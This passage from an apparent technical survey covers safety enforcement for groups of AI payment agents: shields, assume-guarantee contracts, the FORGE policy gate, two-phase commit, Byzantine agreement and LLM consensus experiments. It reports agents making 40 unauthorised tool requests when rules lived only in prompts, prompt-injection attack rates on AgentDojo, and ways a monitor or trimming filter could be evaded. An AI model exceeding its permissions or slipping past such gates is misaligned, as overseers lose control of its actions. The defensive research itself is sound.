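| 2 | – | none | 72.7% | 0% | 27.3% |
| 2 | 1 cell | cautious | 0% | 0% | 5.5% |
| 2 | 1 cell | permissive | 0% | 0% | 90.6% |
| 2 | nothing | permissive | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 3 | – | none | 96.9% | 0% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 1 cell | permissive | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 2 cells | permissive | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |

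The zeros in the collision column overstate safety. With three agents that see one cell, the permissive shield ran out of actions guaranteed to be safe in 41.4% of runs, and a real robot would still have to do something at that moment. Letting the agents see one cell further almost eliminated this problem. For a group that can't communicate, better information may help more than a more sophisticated shield.

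All these experiments used small worlds with known rules. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that shields require knowledge of the environment's dynamics that nobody has for agents built on language models. That is true of an agent with a browser and a command line, but less so of one that can act only through a payment interface, where a short model of the dynamics may cover everything that matters.

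### Agents that rely on one another

Sometimes no agent can guarantee its own safety, however cautious it is. Brorholt and colleagues consider a column of cars in which a separate agent controls each car except the front one. Every car must keep a distance of more than 0 and less than 200 metres from the car ahead. A car in the middle can't prevent the car behind from hitting it, and after a collision it can't guarantee the distance to the car in front. So no shield exists for the middle car if the car behind may do anything.

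In *assume-guarantee reasoning*, each component's guarantee holds as long as the other components keep theirs. A programmer designing the shield for the car in the middle can assume that the car behind won't hit it, because the rear car's own shield guarantees this. The programmer can then compute a small shield for each car separately.

The danger is circularity. Suppose one payment agent guarantees to pay a supplier at most 5,000 as long as the other does the same, and the other gives the matching guarantee. If both pay 6,000, the supplier receives 12,000, but neither agent has violated its contract, because the condition attached to each guarantee was false.

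Brorholt and colleagues avoid this circular reliance by putting the agents in order. Each agent may rely only on the guarantees of those before it, so the first relies on nobody. In the column, the order runs from the rear car forwards. Agents can also avoid it by relying only on each other's past behaviour. If each payment agent guarantees to stay within its limit today provided that the other did so on every earlier day, neither can be the first to exceed its limit.

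Computing separate shields is much faster than computing a central one. For three cars, two of them controlled, the researchers stopped computing the central shield after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. With the maximum distance cut from 200 to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. For the full 200 metres, one car's shield took 6.5 seconds, and all nine controlled cars in a column of ten could use a copy of it.

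Separate shields again forbid some safe behaviour. The second test was a chemical plant with ten linked storage units. No unit may overflow, and the two that supply the customers may not run empty. Those two can't guarantee this alone, so the researchers required every unit to keep some stock, including the other eight, which could sometimes have run empty without harm. They had to find these local conditions by hand, which they call "an art". In the column of cars, the best policy trained without a shield kept the cars closer together than they were with shields, but only at the risk of crashes.

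Each guarantee also depends on the agents earlier in the order obeying their shields. If one car ignores its shield, the proofs for all the cars ahead of it no longer apply. Unlike the payment group, which can tolerate two faulty validators, this method has no tolerance for agents that ignore their shields, so each shield has to sit where its agent can't bypass it.

Bensalem and colleagues weaken the guarantees to probabilistic ones, for a single agent whose actions pass three successive checks. If each guarantee holds with a known probability, the chance that at least one fails is at most the sum of their individual chances of failure. Seven guarantees that each hold with 99% probability would therefore all hold with at least 93% probability, even if the failures are related. Bensalem and colleagues leave open how to extend this to groups of agents and how to estimate the probabilities when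 an agent's successive actions depend on one another.

### Information that passes between agents

The privacy condition can also fail through a combination of individually harmless steps. Suppose a refund agent reads a customer's file and tells a payment agent that the refund is for physiotherapy. The payment agent then copies this into the payment's message line. A rule that stops any agent that has read the file from sending messages outside the group would not prevent this, because the refund agent sent nothing outside the group and the payment agent never opened the file.

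FORGE, the system presented in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, keeps a graph of events to catch such cases. Every message, tool call and tool result is a point in the graph, with an arrow to each later event that it may have influenced. A language model's output can depend on anything in its input, so FORGE draws an arrow from every message the model received to each response. Some of these arrows may be superfluous and lead to unnecessary refusals, but omitting one that is needed can let a violation through.

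The policies are written in Datalog, a language in which rules derive new facts from known ones. For the payment agents, three rules would be enough:

- An event carries private data if it reads the customer file.
- An event carries private data if it depends on an event that carries private data.
- The gate refuses a payment whose message carries private data.

The dependence rule is recursive, so it follows data through any number of agents. The evaluation always finishes because the graph is finite. Before each action, FORGE waits until the graph contains everything the action depends on. If one rule allows the action and another denies it, FORGE denies it.

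FORGE's guarantee requires complete mediation, as every gate does, and a graph that faithfully records the relevant events and dependencies. If two agents exchange notes through a channel that FORGE doesn't monitor, the graph will lack the resulting dependency and the rules can't account for it.

The most relevant test used MALADE, a system of five agents that work together to answer questions about drug side effects. An agent needed a supervisor's approval in the current session before consulting the official drug labels. When this rule was only in their instructions, the agents made 40 unauthorised requests in 15 trials. With FORGE they made none, and all 15 answers were correct in both conditions. The average time per trial rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds, mainly because agents asked for approval after a refusal and tried again. In a separate customer-service test, FORGE's own decisions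 took a median of less than a millisecond.

Tracking dependencies can block many more harmless tasks when the policy is broad. On AgentDojo, the benchmark with planted instructions, a baseline agent that received frequent reminders of the user's request completed 83.7% of the harmless tasks, and attacks on it succeeded in 14.1% of runs. A FORGE policy that refused consequential actions whenever untrusted text was in the agent's context reduced successful attacks to 0.6% of runs, but the agent completed only 33.2% of the harmless tasks. With a more precise policy, which checked where the target of each action came from and whether the user had asked for the action's effect, attacks succeeded in 0.9% of runs and the agent completed 62.5% of the harmless tasks. These runs involved a single agent. In a group, private or untrusted text can spread with every message, so a broad policy would probably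 block even more tasks.

FORGE can also use a language model to check rules that require judgement. In a demonstration with four agents that served one person, an agent dealing with his manager asked his personal agent when he was free. The answer mentioned doctor's appointments and dinner with his parents. The language model flagged the answer for giving reasons as well as times, so FORGE blocked it, and the personal agent's next attempt listed only the times. The paper acknowledges that a cleverly worded answer could get past this check, and it gives no error rate.

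Datalog rules in FORGE can add up amounts, so they could express the cap. One published rule, for example, stops a coding agent from editing once its unchecked changes exceed 1,000 lines. But FORGE waits only for events that an action depends on, and two payments of 6,000 that different agents propose at the same moment don't depend on each other. Waiting therefore doesn't guarantee that either check counts the other payment. To enforce a cap, the gate has to check payments one at a time or check the batch as a whole.

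### When only part of the action takes effect

Approving a batch as a whole is sound only if the batch also takes effect as a whole. So far the bank has carried out every batch completely or not at all. Suppose the company has a reserve of 8,000, which must stay above 5,000, and a batch pays out 6,000 and collects 6,000 from a customer. The gate computes a final balance of 8,000 and approves the batch. If the payment goes through but the collection fails, the reserve falls to 2,000.

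Shields have the same weakness because their models treat a joint action as a single step, so a shield can approve a pair of moves without approving either move on its own. For example, if a blue agent is directly to the left of an orange one, both can safely move right together. But if the orange agent's motor fails, the blue agent drives into it.

Databases deal with this problem through *atomic commitment*, which makes several participants either all carry out their parts or all cancel them. The standard protocol is two-phase commit:

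1. A coordinator asks every participant to prepare. The company's bank sets aside 6,000 for the payment, and the customer's bank sets aside 6,000 for the collection.
2. A participant answers yes only if it can now carry out its part even after a crash, and it first stores a record that lets it do so.
3. If every answer is yes, the coordinator records the decision to go ahead and tells everyone. If any answer is no or fails to arrive, it tells everyone to cancel.

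In this vote, each participant states whether it can do its part, and a single no is enough to cancel. The validators' vote is on whether a batch is permitted.

The protocol has a known weakness. A participant that answers yes and then loses contact with the coordinator has to wait, with the 6,000 still set aside, because it can't safely go ahead or cancel without knowing the decision. The protocol also assumes that participants are truthful, so it doesn't protect against a faulty one that answers yes and then does nothing. Even when everything works, the two banks may act a few minutes apart. If the payment comes first, the reserve is below 5,000 until the other bank acts, which breaks a condition that applies at every moment.

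Irreversible actions are harder to handle because the protocol needs a stage at which an action is certain to be possible but hasn't happened yet. A bank can provide this stage by setting money aside, but an ordinary email system can't, since an email is either unsent or sent. Without such a stage, the usual substitute is a compensating action, such as asking for the money back. That is a new action, which can itself fail. Even if it succeeds, the reserve was still at 2,000 for an afternoon, so the history already contains a bad prefix, in the terms used for written rules.

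Often, ordering the steps solves the problem more simply. If the company collects first, the reserve rises to 14,000 and then falls to 8,000, so it stays above 5,000 wherever the sequence stops. The gate can check this by testing the balance after every step instead of only at the end, if the bank keeps to the order and waits for the collection to become final before continuing. More generally, steps that can fail or be undone should come first, and the irreversible step last. This works when only one step is irreversible. If a batch contains two irreversible steps that are safe only together, and neither has a preparation stage, one has to go first, and the other may never happen.

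## Agreement protocols that accept only permitted actions

A gate that runs the code for the cap can refuse a failing batch without any vote. But enforcement then depends on one program on one machine, and the gate cannot choose among the batches that would pass. With an agreement protocol, the seven validators settle on one batch and each checks it, so the gate only has to verify five signatures.

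### Which decisions are admissible

In *Byzantine agreement*, each validator may start with its own proposal, and the protocol must have two properties. *Termination* means that every correct validator eventually decides. *Agreement* means that no two correct validators decide differently. *On the Validity of Consensus* (Civit, Gilbert and colleagues, 2023) points out that a group can satisfy both by always deciding on one value fixed in advance. Every definition therefore adds a third property, *validity*, which determines the admissible decisions.

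Cachin, Kursawe, Petzold and Shoup introduced *external validity* in 2001. *Quick Order Fairness* (Cachin, Mićić and colleagues, 2021) defines it using a predicate *P* that every validator knows and can compute efficiently. A correct validator decides on a value *v* only if *P*(*v*) is true. A proposal may include evidence that the predicate needs, such as a signed invoice. A batch that passes is admissible even if a faulty agent proposed it.

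Most other validity properties refer to what the correct validators proposed:

- *Strong validity*, or strong unanimity: if all correct validators propose the same value, they may decide only on that value.
- *Weak validity*: the same, but only when every validator is correct.
- *Correct-proposal validity*: the decision must be something that a correct validator proposed.
- *Convex validity*: the decision must lie within the range of the correct validators' proposals.

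None of these validity conditions enforces the cap. If all five correct agents propose to pay a supplier 12,000, strong validity requires the group to pay it. If their proposals differ even slightly, strong validity allows any decision. *Validity in Network-Agnostic Byzantine Agreement* (Constantinescu, Dufay and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a group agreeing on a room's temperature. Honest measurements always differ a little, so under strong validity the group may adopt a faulty member's figure. Convex validity prevents this, but it still allows a payment of 11,000 if correct agents propose 8,000 and 12,000.

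A protocol can guarantee both strong validity and external validity. *Efficient Signature-Free Validated Agreement* (Civit, Dzulfikar and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple way to do this, assuming that correct validators propose only valid values. The validators run a protocol for each property in parallel. They adopt the result of the strong-validity protocol if it passes the predicate, and otherwise the result of the external-validity protocol.

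### One decision, step by step

The best-known protocol of this type is PBFT (Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance). It works in *views*, periods in which one validator is the leader. A simplified version for the payment agents, with *n* = 7, *f* = 2 and *q* = 5, goes as follows:

1. **Proposal.** The leader sends all validators a batch, together with the view number and the position that the batch would take in the log, the numbered list of all batches so far.
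2. **Check.** Each validator runs the predicate on the batch. If the batch fails, the validator doesn't vote for it.
3. **First vote.** If the batch passes, the validator signs a vote for it and sends the vote to everyone. A correct validator casts at most one first vote in each view for each position. Five matching votes form a first certificate.
4. **Second vote.** A validator that has the first certificate stores it and signs a second vote. Five second votes form the final certificate.
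5. **Decision.** Anyone who holds the final certificate can treat the batch as decided. The gate checks the five signatures and sends the batch to the bank.
6. **Change of leader.** If a validator sees no decision within a set time, it stops voting in this view and sends the next leader a signed report with the latest first certificate it has stored. The new leader needs five such reports. If any of them contains a certificate, the leader must propose the batch from the most recent one. Otherwise it may propose a batch of its own. It passes on the reports so that the others can check its choice.

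The first certificate already proves that five validators accepted the batch, but the second vote is needed in case the leader changes. *Blockchain Consensus Protocols in the Wild* (Cachin and Vukolić, 2017) shows what can happen without it in Tangaroa, a protocol from a university class project that became popular among blockchain developers. In the example, there are four validators, A to D, and a batch needs three votes. D is faulty and leads. It gets A to accept a batch on the votes of A, B and D, but B never sees the complete set of votes. D then brings about a change of leader to C, and the network delays all further messages to A. C has not seen the batch, so it proposes another and gets it accepted with the votes of B, C and D. A and C have now decided differently, although B voted only once under each leader.

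The second vote prevents this. Suppose five validators have cast second votes for a batch. Each correct validator among them stored the batch's first certificate before voting. A new leader collects reports from five validators. Any two groups of five share a correct validator, so at least one report contains the certificate, and the leader must propose the same batch. The same argument applies to each later view, so none can produce a certificate for another batch at that position.

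### Why the quorum is five

The protocol relies on three facts about a quorum of five.

Only the two faulty validators can vote for a failing batch, so it never gets a certificate. This is enough to prove external validity, without assumptions about the leader or the speed of the network. The proof assumes that correct validators never misjudge a batch, which is a safe assumption when they check the cap but much less safe when they rely on a model's opinion about privacy.

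Any two certificates share a correct validator, which votes for at most one batch per view. Conflicting certificates therefore can't both form in one view, and the rule for changing leaders extends this guarantee to later views.

Five correct validators are also enough for progress, because they can supply all the votes needed in both rounds even if the two faulty validators never send a message.

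The table shows how these facts depend on the quorum when two of the seven may be faulty.

| Quorum | Correct votes in a certificate (at least) | Validators shared by two certificates (at least) | Silent validators it can tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 7 | 5 | 7 | 0 |

External validity requires at least 1 in the second column, agreement at least 3 in the third, and progress at least 2 in the fourth. Only a quorum of five meets all three. In general, progress requires *q* ≤ *n* − *f*, and agreement requires 2*q* − *n* ≥ *f* + 1. Both can hold only if *n* is at least 3*f* + 1, so tolerating two faults requires at least seven validators.

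External validity tolerates more faulty validators than agreement does. If four validators are faulty instead of two, each certificate still contains at least one correct vote, so each certified batch has passed the predicate. But with only three faulty validators, two different batches can get certificates for the same position. Each might pay the same supplier 6,000, which is within the cap, but together they would pay 12,000. A condition that depends on earlier payments is therefore only as safe as the agreement about those payments. The gate can limit the damage by keeping its own record and refusing a second batch for a position it has already filled.

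Progress also requires a correct leader eventually. If the validators take turns in a fixed order, at most two faulty leaders can serve in a row before a correct one. Tangaroa lacked this safeguard too. Any node could run for leader after a random wait, but other nodes couldn't check that it had waited, so a malicious node could always become leader first and then do nothing. Even a correct leader wastes its turn if it proposes a batch over the cap, so it should run the predicate on a batch before proposing it.

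### When messages are late

In an *asynchronous* network, every message between correct validators eventually arrives, but there is no limit on how long it takes. No amount of waiting can therefore show whether a silent validator is faulty or just has a slow connection. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in the 1980s that no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision in such a network, even if the only possible failure is one participant crashing.

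PBFT and its relatives avoid this by assuming *eventual synchrony*, which means that messages may be arbitrarily late for a while, but from some unknown moment on they arrive within a fixed time. Until then the group may get stuck. An attacker who controls the network can stop every batch by holding back each leader's messages until that leader's turn is over. The worst result of such delays for the company is late payment. The attacker can't use them to get a failing batch accepted or to make correct validators reach different decisions, because the arguments about overlapping votes don't depend on timing.

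Protocols that make some choices at random can do without this assumption. They decide with probability 1, but how long they will take can't be known in advance. In a common method, every validator acts as a leader, and a shared random draw picks the winner only after the proposals have spread, so an attacker doesn't know whose messages to delay. *Validated Asynchronous Byzantine Agreement with Optimal Resilience and Asymptotically Optimal Time* (Abraham, Malkhi and Spiegelman, 2018) gives such a protocol with external validity. It tolerates faults in fewer than a third of the validators, and its expected running time does not grow with the number of validators.

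At the other extreme, a *synchronous* network has a known limit on delays. With signatures, a group can then achieve strong validity even if just under half of its members are faulty, such as three of seven. Constantinescu and colleagues studied protocols that must work in either kind of network when the participants don't know which kind they are in. Their result covers validity properties that depend on the correct participants' proposals, except trivial ones that a fixed answer satisfies. A protocol that must tolerate *s* faults when messages are on time and *a* faults when they are late needs more than 2*s* + *a* participants, even with signatures. Seven validators can therefore tolerate two faults in both cases, or three when messages are on time and none when they are late. The second option is a poor choice for payments, because an attacker may be able to slow the network down.

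### What the predicate has to be

The proof of external validity assumes that the correct validators either all accept an entry or all refuse it. Cachin and Vukolić state the condition for this as a requirement that any two correct validators that have accepted the same sequence of entries must agree on whether the next entry passes. The predicate therefore has to be *deterministic*, always giving the same answer to the same input, and each validator must be able to compute it *locally*, from the entry and the log. All of them must also apply it to the same state.

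Suppose instead that each validator looks up the list of approved suppliers on a website when it votes, and that the list changes during the voting. Three of the five correct validators find the supplier on the list and vote for the batch, and the other two don't. By voting for it or staying silent, the two faulty validators can then decide whether the batch is accepted, which the quorum was supposed to prevent.

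Relying on each validator's own clock causes the same problem, because around midnight some validators will count a payment towards Tuesday and others towards Wednesday. Putting the outside information into the log solves both problems. The finance office publishes each new version of the supplier list as a signed entry, and the trusted clock adds an entry when a new day begins. Every validator then finds the same list and the same day at the same position in the log. Classifier results are harder to make consistent, because the same model can produce slightly different scores on different machines.

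### Two payments of 6,000

The order of the log matters even when every validator runs the same code. Suppose the log ends at position 40 and a supplier has received nothing today. To save time, the leader proposes the batches for positions 41 and 42 together, each paying the supplier 6,000. If the validators test both batches against the state after position 40, both pass. The supplier then receives 12,000, which is over its daily limit, even though every validator ran the code correctly and every certificate is genuine.

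The validators must test batch 42 against the state after batch 41, where the total would be 12,000, and refuse it. They can wait until the group has decided on position 41. If waiting is too slow, the proposal for position 42 can include a cryptographic hash of batch 41, a short code that in practice matches only that batch. A vote for batch 42 is then valid only if the hashed batch ends up at position 41. A validator that has missed an entry must fetch it before voting again.

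Cachin and Vukolić mention another design, in which the group first agrees on the order of all entries, valid or not. Each validator then goes through the finished log and skips any batch that fails at its position. This avoids the problem with outdated states, but a client can clog the log with invalid entries. A certificate in this design proves only that a batch has a place in the log, so the gate has to run the code itself to check whether the batch passed.

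Even with correct checks, the order of batches can determine which payment goes through. If one agent wants to pay a supplier's invoice for 7,000 and another wants to pay the same supplier 6,000, only the batch that comes first will pass. A faulty leader can choose which comes first without breaking any rule. Financial markets on blockchains have a similar problem, because a participant who sees a large purchase coming can buy the same asset just before it and sell at a higher price just after.

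Cachin and colleagues propose a limit on this power. If the correct validators that received payment X before payment Y outnumber those that received Y first by more than 2*f*, the log must not place Y before X. With seven validators and two faults, the difference must be more than four, so the rule applies only when all five correct validators received X first. They show that no protocol can guarantee a fair order when the difference is smaller than 2*f*. The majority order can also form a cycle. If three validators received the payments in the orders XYZ, YZX and ZXY, then a majority received X before Y, a majority received Y before Z, and a majority received Z before X. Their protocol may deliver such payments together as an unordered set. This isn't enough for the cap, since someone still has to decide which payment counts first.

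### What faulty validators can still choose

External validity rules out forbidden batches but doesn't restrict the choice among permitted ones. A faulty agent leading the group can leave out a supplier it wants to harm, or add an invoice for 8,000 from an account a thief controls. The correct validators will still vote for the batch if it passes the validity check. Goren, Moses and Spiegelman (2020), in *Probabilistic Indistinguishability and the Quality of Validity in Byzantine Agreement*, note that this can happen even when all the correct participants started with the same proposal.

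A fallback action makes the guarantee weaker still. The empty batch pays nobody and contains no messages, so it satisfies both of the finance office's conditions. If all seven agents send the empty batch every day, they achieve termination, agreement and external validity without exchanging any messages. Cohen, Keidar and Spiegelman (2022), in *Make Every Word Count*, observe that external validity alone is trivial to satisfy whenever everyone knows a value that passes. The definition by Cachin and colleagues partly closes this gap by requiring the group to adopt a batch if every member is correct and proposes it. This requirement no longer applies if even one member is faulty or proposes a different batch.

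A stricter predicate helps with both problems. Cohen and colleagues note that external validity is normally used with signatures, so that anyone can verify a valid value but only certain parties can create one. The finance office could require every payment to carry an order number signed by the purchasing department. A faulty agent could then not invent a payment, though it could still leave payments out. To exclude the empty batch as well, the predicate would have to reject it whenever signed orders are waiting, which would leave the group without its fallback action on those days.

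Cohen and colleagues also define *unique validity*, which lets a group fall back on "no decision" only if more than one valid value exists in that run. A value exists if a correct participant proposed it or a faulty one could produce it. With the cap as the predicate, this rule has no effect, because a faulty agent can always make up a second batch that passes. The rule becomes useful when valid values are hard to produce. Suppose a batch is valid only if three of the seven validators have signed that it was their own initial proposal. If all five correct validators start with the same batch, the two faulty ones can't collect three signatures for any other, so the group has to adopt it. The definition doesn't specify how correct validators obtain a valid batch when their proposals differ, so a protocol has to provide for that separately.

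*Decision quality* concerns how likely a protocol is to adopt a correct participant's proposal. Goren and colleagues report that Abraham and colleagues added this requirement to external validity, and that their protocol adopts such a proposal with a probability of at least one half. Goren and colleagues then worked out the exact limit for asynchronous networks of *n* = 3*f* + 1 validators, of which at most *f* are faulty. If *a* validators are actually faulty, no protocol can in general guarantee a probability above 1 − *a*/(*n* − *f*). For seven validators, the limit is 3/5 if two are faulty, 4/5 if one is, and 1 if none are.

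The group can't wait for every validator, so an attacker can delay the messages of two correct ones until the decision is made. The group then chooses among five proposals, two of them from faulty validators that otherwise follow the protocol. The messages don't reveal which two proposals are faulty. A protocol that gave some proposals more than a one-fifth chance each would favour the faulty ones in another run that looks the same to the correct validators. A protocol can therefore guarantee at most a 3/5 chance of choosing a correct validator's proposal, below the 5/7 that a fair draw among all seven would give.

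Goren and colleagues also show that a protocol can reach this limit. The participants first run a protocol that adopts a proposal if all correct participants make it. If that ends without a result, they run the protocol by Abraham and colleagues. The guarantee is therefore much better for agents that tend to propose the same batch.

A probability of 3/5 helps against an attacker who needs to win often, for instance to delay a competitor's payments for months, but offers little protection against one who needs to win only once. If a thief's batch has a 2/5 chance of winning each day, independently of other days, the chance that it never wins in ten days is about 0.6%. The purchase orders are a better defence against the thief because they make the batch impermissible.

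None of the validity properties discussed here guarantees a good decision. A correct agent may propose paying the right suppliers in a foolish order, and every validator will accept the proposal if it passes the validity check.

### Which validity properties a group can achieve

A protocol usually cannot guarantee that every decision comes from a correct agent, and Civit and colleagues explain why in their 2023 paper. They describe a validity property as a table that lists the admissible decisions for every possible set of correct validators and their proposals. They then ask which tables a deterministic protocol can satisfy in an eventually synchronous network.

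After hearing from five of seven validators, a correct validator must be ready to decide, since the other two may be faulty and never send a message. But those two may instead be correct and slow, and two of the five it heard from may be faulty. Its decision must therefore be admissible in every situation that fits what it has heard, which Civit and colleagues call the *similarity condition*. They prove that when *n* is greater than 3*f*, a protocol exists for a validity property exactly when there is a computable way to find such a decision.

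The requirement that the agents adopt a correct agent's proposal fails this test. If all five proposals differ, any of them could be from a faulty validator, so none is safe to adopt. The requirement can be met if there are only two options, such as "pay" and "don't pay", because at least three of the five validators must then agree, and at least one of those three is correct. With thousands of possible batches, three validators might not propose the same one.

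When *n* validators must tolerate *f* faults and *n* is 3*f* or less, a protocol can guarantee only trivial properties, meaning those for which some fixed decision is always admissible. Six validators with two faults therefore can't guarantee any nontrivial property.

Civit and colleagues give one general protocol, Universal, for the achievable properties. The validators first agree on a list of *n* − *f* signed proposals, then each applies the same function to the list to get the decision. External validity doesn't fit into their tables because it concerns the content of a decision, not how the decision relates to the correct validators' proposals. They sketch an extension for it, which they describe as incomplete.

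### What agreement costs

Civit and colleagues also show that every non-trivial property in their framework needs a number of messages that grows with the square of *f*. The proof considers a group of *f*/2 validators. If the correct validators send at most (*f*/2)² messages in total, at least one member of the group receives no more than *f*/2. An attacker can make the senders of those messages faulty, so that this member receives none. It must still decide eventually, and may decide differently from the rest. With 100 faults, a protocol therefore needs more than 2,500 messages in the worst case. Universal needs on the order of *n*² messages, so the bound is tight when *f* is a fixed share of *n*.

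For seven agents these bounds hardly matter. One decision in the protocol above takes 6 messages for the proposal and 42 for each of the two rounds of votes, or 90 in total. Batch size can matter more, because nobody can run the predicate without the complete batch. If the validators attach a batch of *L* bits to every message, they send on the order of *n*²*L* bits. Cachin and colleagues give best-case figures of *n*²*L* for PBFT and *nL* for the later protocol HotStuff. Both figures rise by a factor of *n* in the worst case.

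Protocols for large values often cut the value into coded pieces, and any large enough set of pieces can restore the whole. But a validator can't test a batch against the cap without first reassembling it, and faulty validators could make it repeatedly reassemble invalid batches. Earlier protocols solved this with signatures, which let a validator prove that it has seen the complete value and that the value is valid. Civit and colleagues (2024) present two protocols for synchronous networks that don't use signatures and that also satisfy strong validity. HashExt uses only hashes, and ErrorFreeExt uses no cryptography at all, so its guarantee holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power.

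*Predictions Can Only Help! Communication Efficient Byzantine Agreement with Predictions* (Dufay and Dzulfikar, 2026) presents protocols that use unreliable advice to save time. Each validator receives a guess about which of the others are faulty, for example from an AI tool that monitors the network. Without this advice, the number of rounds has to grow with the number of validators that are actually faulty, but few rounds are enough when the guesses are mostly right. If the guesses are wrong, the decision is still safe and the protocol is at worst about as slow as one without advice, which makes this a good way to use a fallible model. The protocols guarantee strong validity but not external validity, so the payment agents would have to combine them with another protocol, for instance by running the two in parallel.

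The table compares the main results. *a* is the number of validators that are actually faulty, *κ* is the length of a hash or signature, and *B* is the number of wrong guesses. A "word" holds a fixed number of values and signatures. The complexity bounds omit constant factors.

| Protocol | Network | Faults tolerated | Validity | Communication | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues, 2018 | asynchronous | under *n*/3 | external | *n*² words (expected) | constant (expected) |
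| Cohen and colleagues, 2022 | synchronous | under *n*/2 | unique | *n*(*a* + 1) words | – |
| HashExt, 2024 | synchronous | under *n*/3 | external and strong | *nL* + *n*³*κ* bits | *a* + 1 rounds |
| ErrorFreeExt, 2024 | synchronous | under *n*/3 | external and strong | (*nL* + *n*²) log *n* bits | *a* + 1 rounds |
| Dufay and Dzulfikar, 2026, with signatures | synchronous | nearly *n*/2 | strong | *n*²*κ* bits | the smaller of *B*/*n* and *a* rounds |

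The protocol by Abraham and colleagues, which replaced one from 2001 that needed on the order of *n*³ words, is the only one in the table that works without a limit on message delays. The synchronous protocols are suitable for seven agents in one data centre with a reliable internal network. If the agents belong to different companies and communicate over the internet, late messages are normal, and a protocol whose safety depends on messages arriving on time could certify two different batches.

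## How language-model agents behave when they must agree

The proofs for agreement protocols assume that a correct validator follows every step exactly. A program does this reliably, but a language model that has read the steps in a prompt may not. A company using language models as validators must therefore decide which steps to leave to them.

There are two basic designs. In *prompted agreement*, the models exchange messages under an instruction to settle on one answer, and they decide whose view to adopt and when to stop. In a *coded protocol*, ordinary software carries the messages, counts and signs the votes and enforces the deadlines, while the models only propose and judge batches. Mixtures are common. For example, software may count the models' votes on whether to end the discussion.

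### Agreeing on a number

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested prompted agreement on a very easy task. Each agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50, and the group must agree on one number. No agent has a reason to prefer any number. In each round, every agent sends the others a number and a short justification, then votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two-thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The result is a "valid consensus" if all honest agents then hold the same number and at least one of them started with it.

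If every agent is honest and every message arrives, a program can reach agreement in one round by having each agent send its number and then adopt the lowest. The language models reached valid consensus in only 41.6% of 600 runs without adversaries. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Groups of 4 succeeded in 46.6% of runs and groups of 16 in 33.3%.

Qwen3-14B also reached valid consensus less often when the prompt warned that malicious agents might be present, although there were none. It did so in 59.1% of runs with the warning and 75.4% without it, and took about twice as long with the warning. Warning payment agents about fraud is otherwise sensible, but a company that does so may find that they finish fewer batches.

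Most failures were timeouts. When Berdoz and colleagues added between one and four malicious agents to eight honest ones, valid consensus became rarer still, but the groups seldom stopped on an invalid result. For the company, a timeout would mean a late payment, which is better than a forbidden one. However, the malicious agents were told to prevent agreement and could succeed by causing a timeout, so the experiment provides little evidence about an attacker who wants the group to adopt a particular batch. The malicious agents also had to send everyone the same message, so they couldn't show different batches to different validators.

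"Valid" in this study is close to what distributed computing calls correct-proposal validity, and it does not involve a safety predicate. If the numbers were payments in thousands and the cap were 10, an agreement on 37 would still count as valid if an honest agent had started with 37.

### Discarding the extremes

*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) compared such groups with the theoretical limit. The experiments used 15 honest agents running Llama-3.2-3B and increasing numbers of malicious ones. The one-third bound allows for up to seven malicious agents here, because seven is less than a third of the resulting 22, but the groups often failed to agree with fewer. With two malicious agents, they agreed in 40% of 10-round runs, 70% of 20-round runs and 20% of 30-round runs. With six, they never agreed. Each figure comes from only ten runs. The results are consistent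 with the theorem, which guarantees that a suitable procedure exists but not that agents will find it when asked to agree.

The researchers then added a filter from classical consensus research. Before a model sees the numbers from the previous round, software removes as many of the lowest and of the highest as there may be malicious agents. With seven numbers and up to two malicious agents, it works as follows:

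1. The numbers are 0, 21, 23, 24, 26, 28 and 50. The malicious agents sent 0 and 50, but the software doesn't know this.
2. The software removes the two lowest (0 and 21) and the two highest (28 and 50).
3. The model sees 23, 24 and 26, and proposes its next number.

The filter has removed two honest numbers, but every number left lies within the range of the honest ones. A number below all the honest ones could survive only if the filter had removed two that were at least as low. That would make three malicious numbers, one more than the assumption allows. The same argument applies to a number above all the honest ones.

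With the filter, the agents agreed in about 100% of runs. The filter also worked when the software assumed six malicious agents but there were only four, two or none. With no malicious agents, it raised agreement from 60% to 100%, which suggests that it helps partly by giving the models fewer numbers to choose from.

The malicious agents in these runs didn't know about the filter and pushed towards 0 or 50, the values it removes. Anand and Pappas warn that an adversary could evade the filter by staying inside the honest range. If both malicious agents had sent 25 in the example, the model would have received 24, 25 and 25, and the pair could have sent something else in the next round to keep the group's numbers changing. The classical guarantee also prescribes how each agent computes its next number from those that remain. Here the model chose that number, so the 100% figure is a measured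 result that the guarantee doesn't cover.

The filter is hard to apply to payments because a batch is a list of recipients, amounts and messages, and such lists have no natural order from lowest to highest. Even for a single amount, the filter could at best provide convex validity, which doesn't enforce the cap.

Both studies used simple numbers and small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They show that prompted agreement can fail on a trivial task, but they are weak evidence of how often the strongest current models would fail.

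### Stronger models

Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026), in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, on a harder task. In each game, 36 agents had to agree on red or blue within 50 rounds, and each saw only the choices of the agents it was linked to. Half preferred red and half blue. An agent earned £0.20 if everyone chose its preferred colour, £0.15 if everyone chose the other, and nothing if they disagreed.

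GPT-5.6 Sol reached agreement in 129 of 180 games, or about 72%. Six older open models did so in 165 of 2,160, or 7.6%. The open models also played under conditions that the researchers didn't try with GPT-5.6 Sol, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the low scores in the number game are due in large part to the models.

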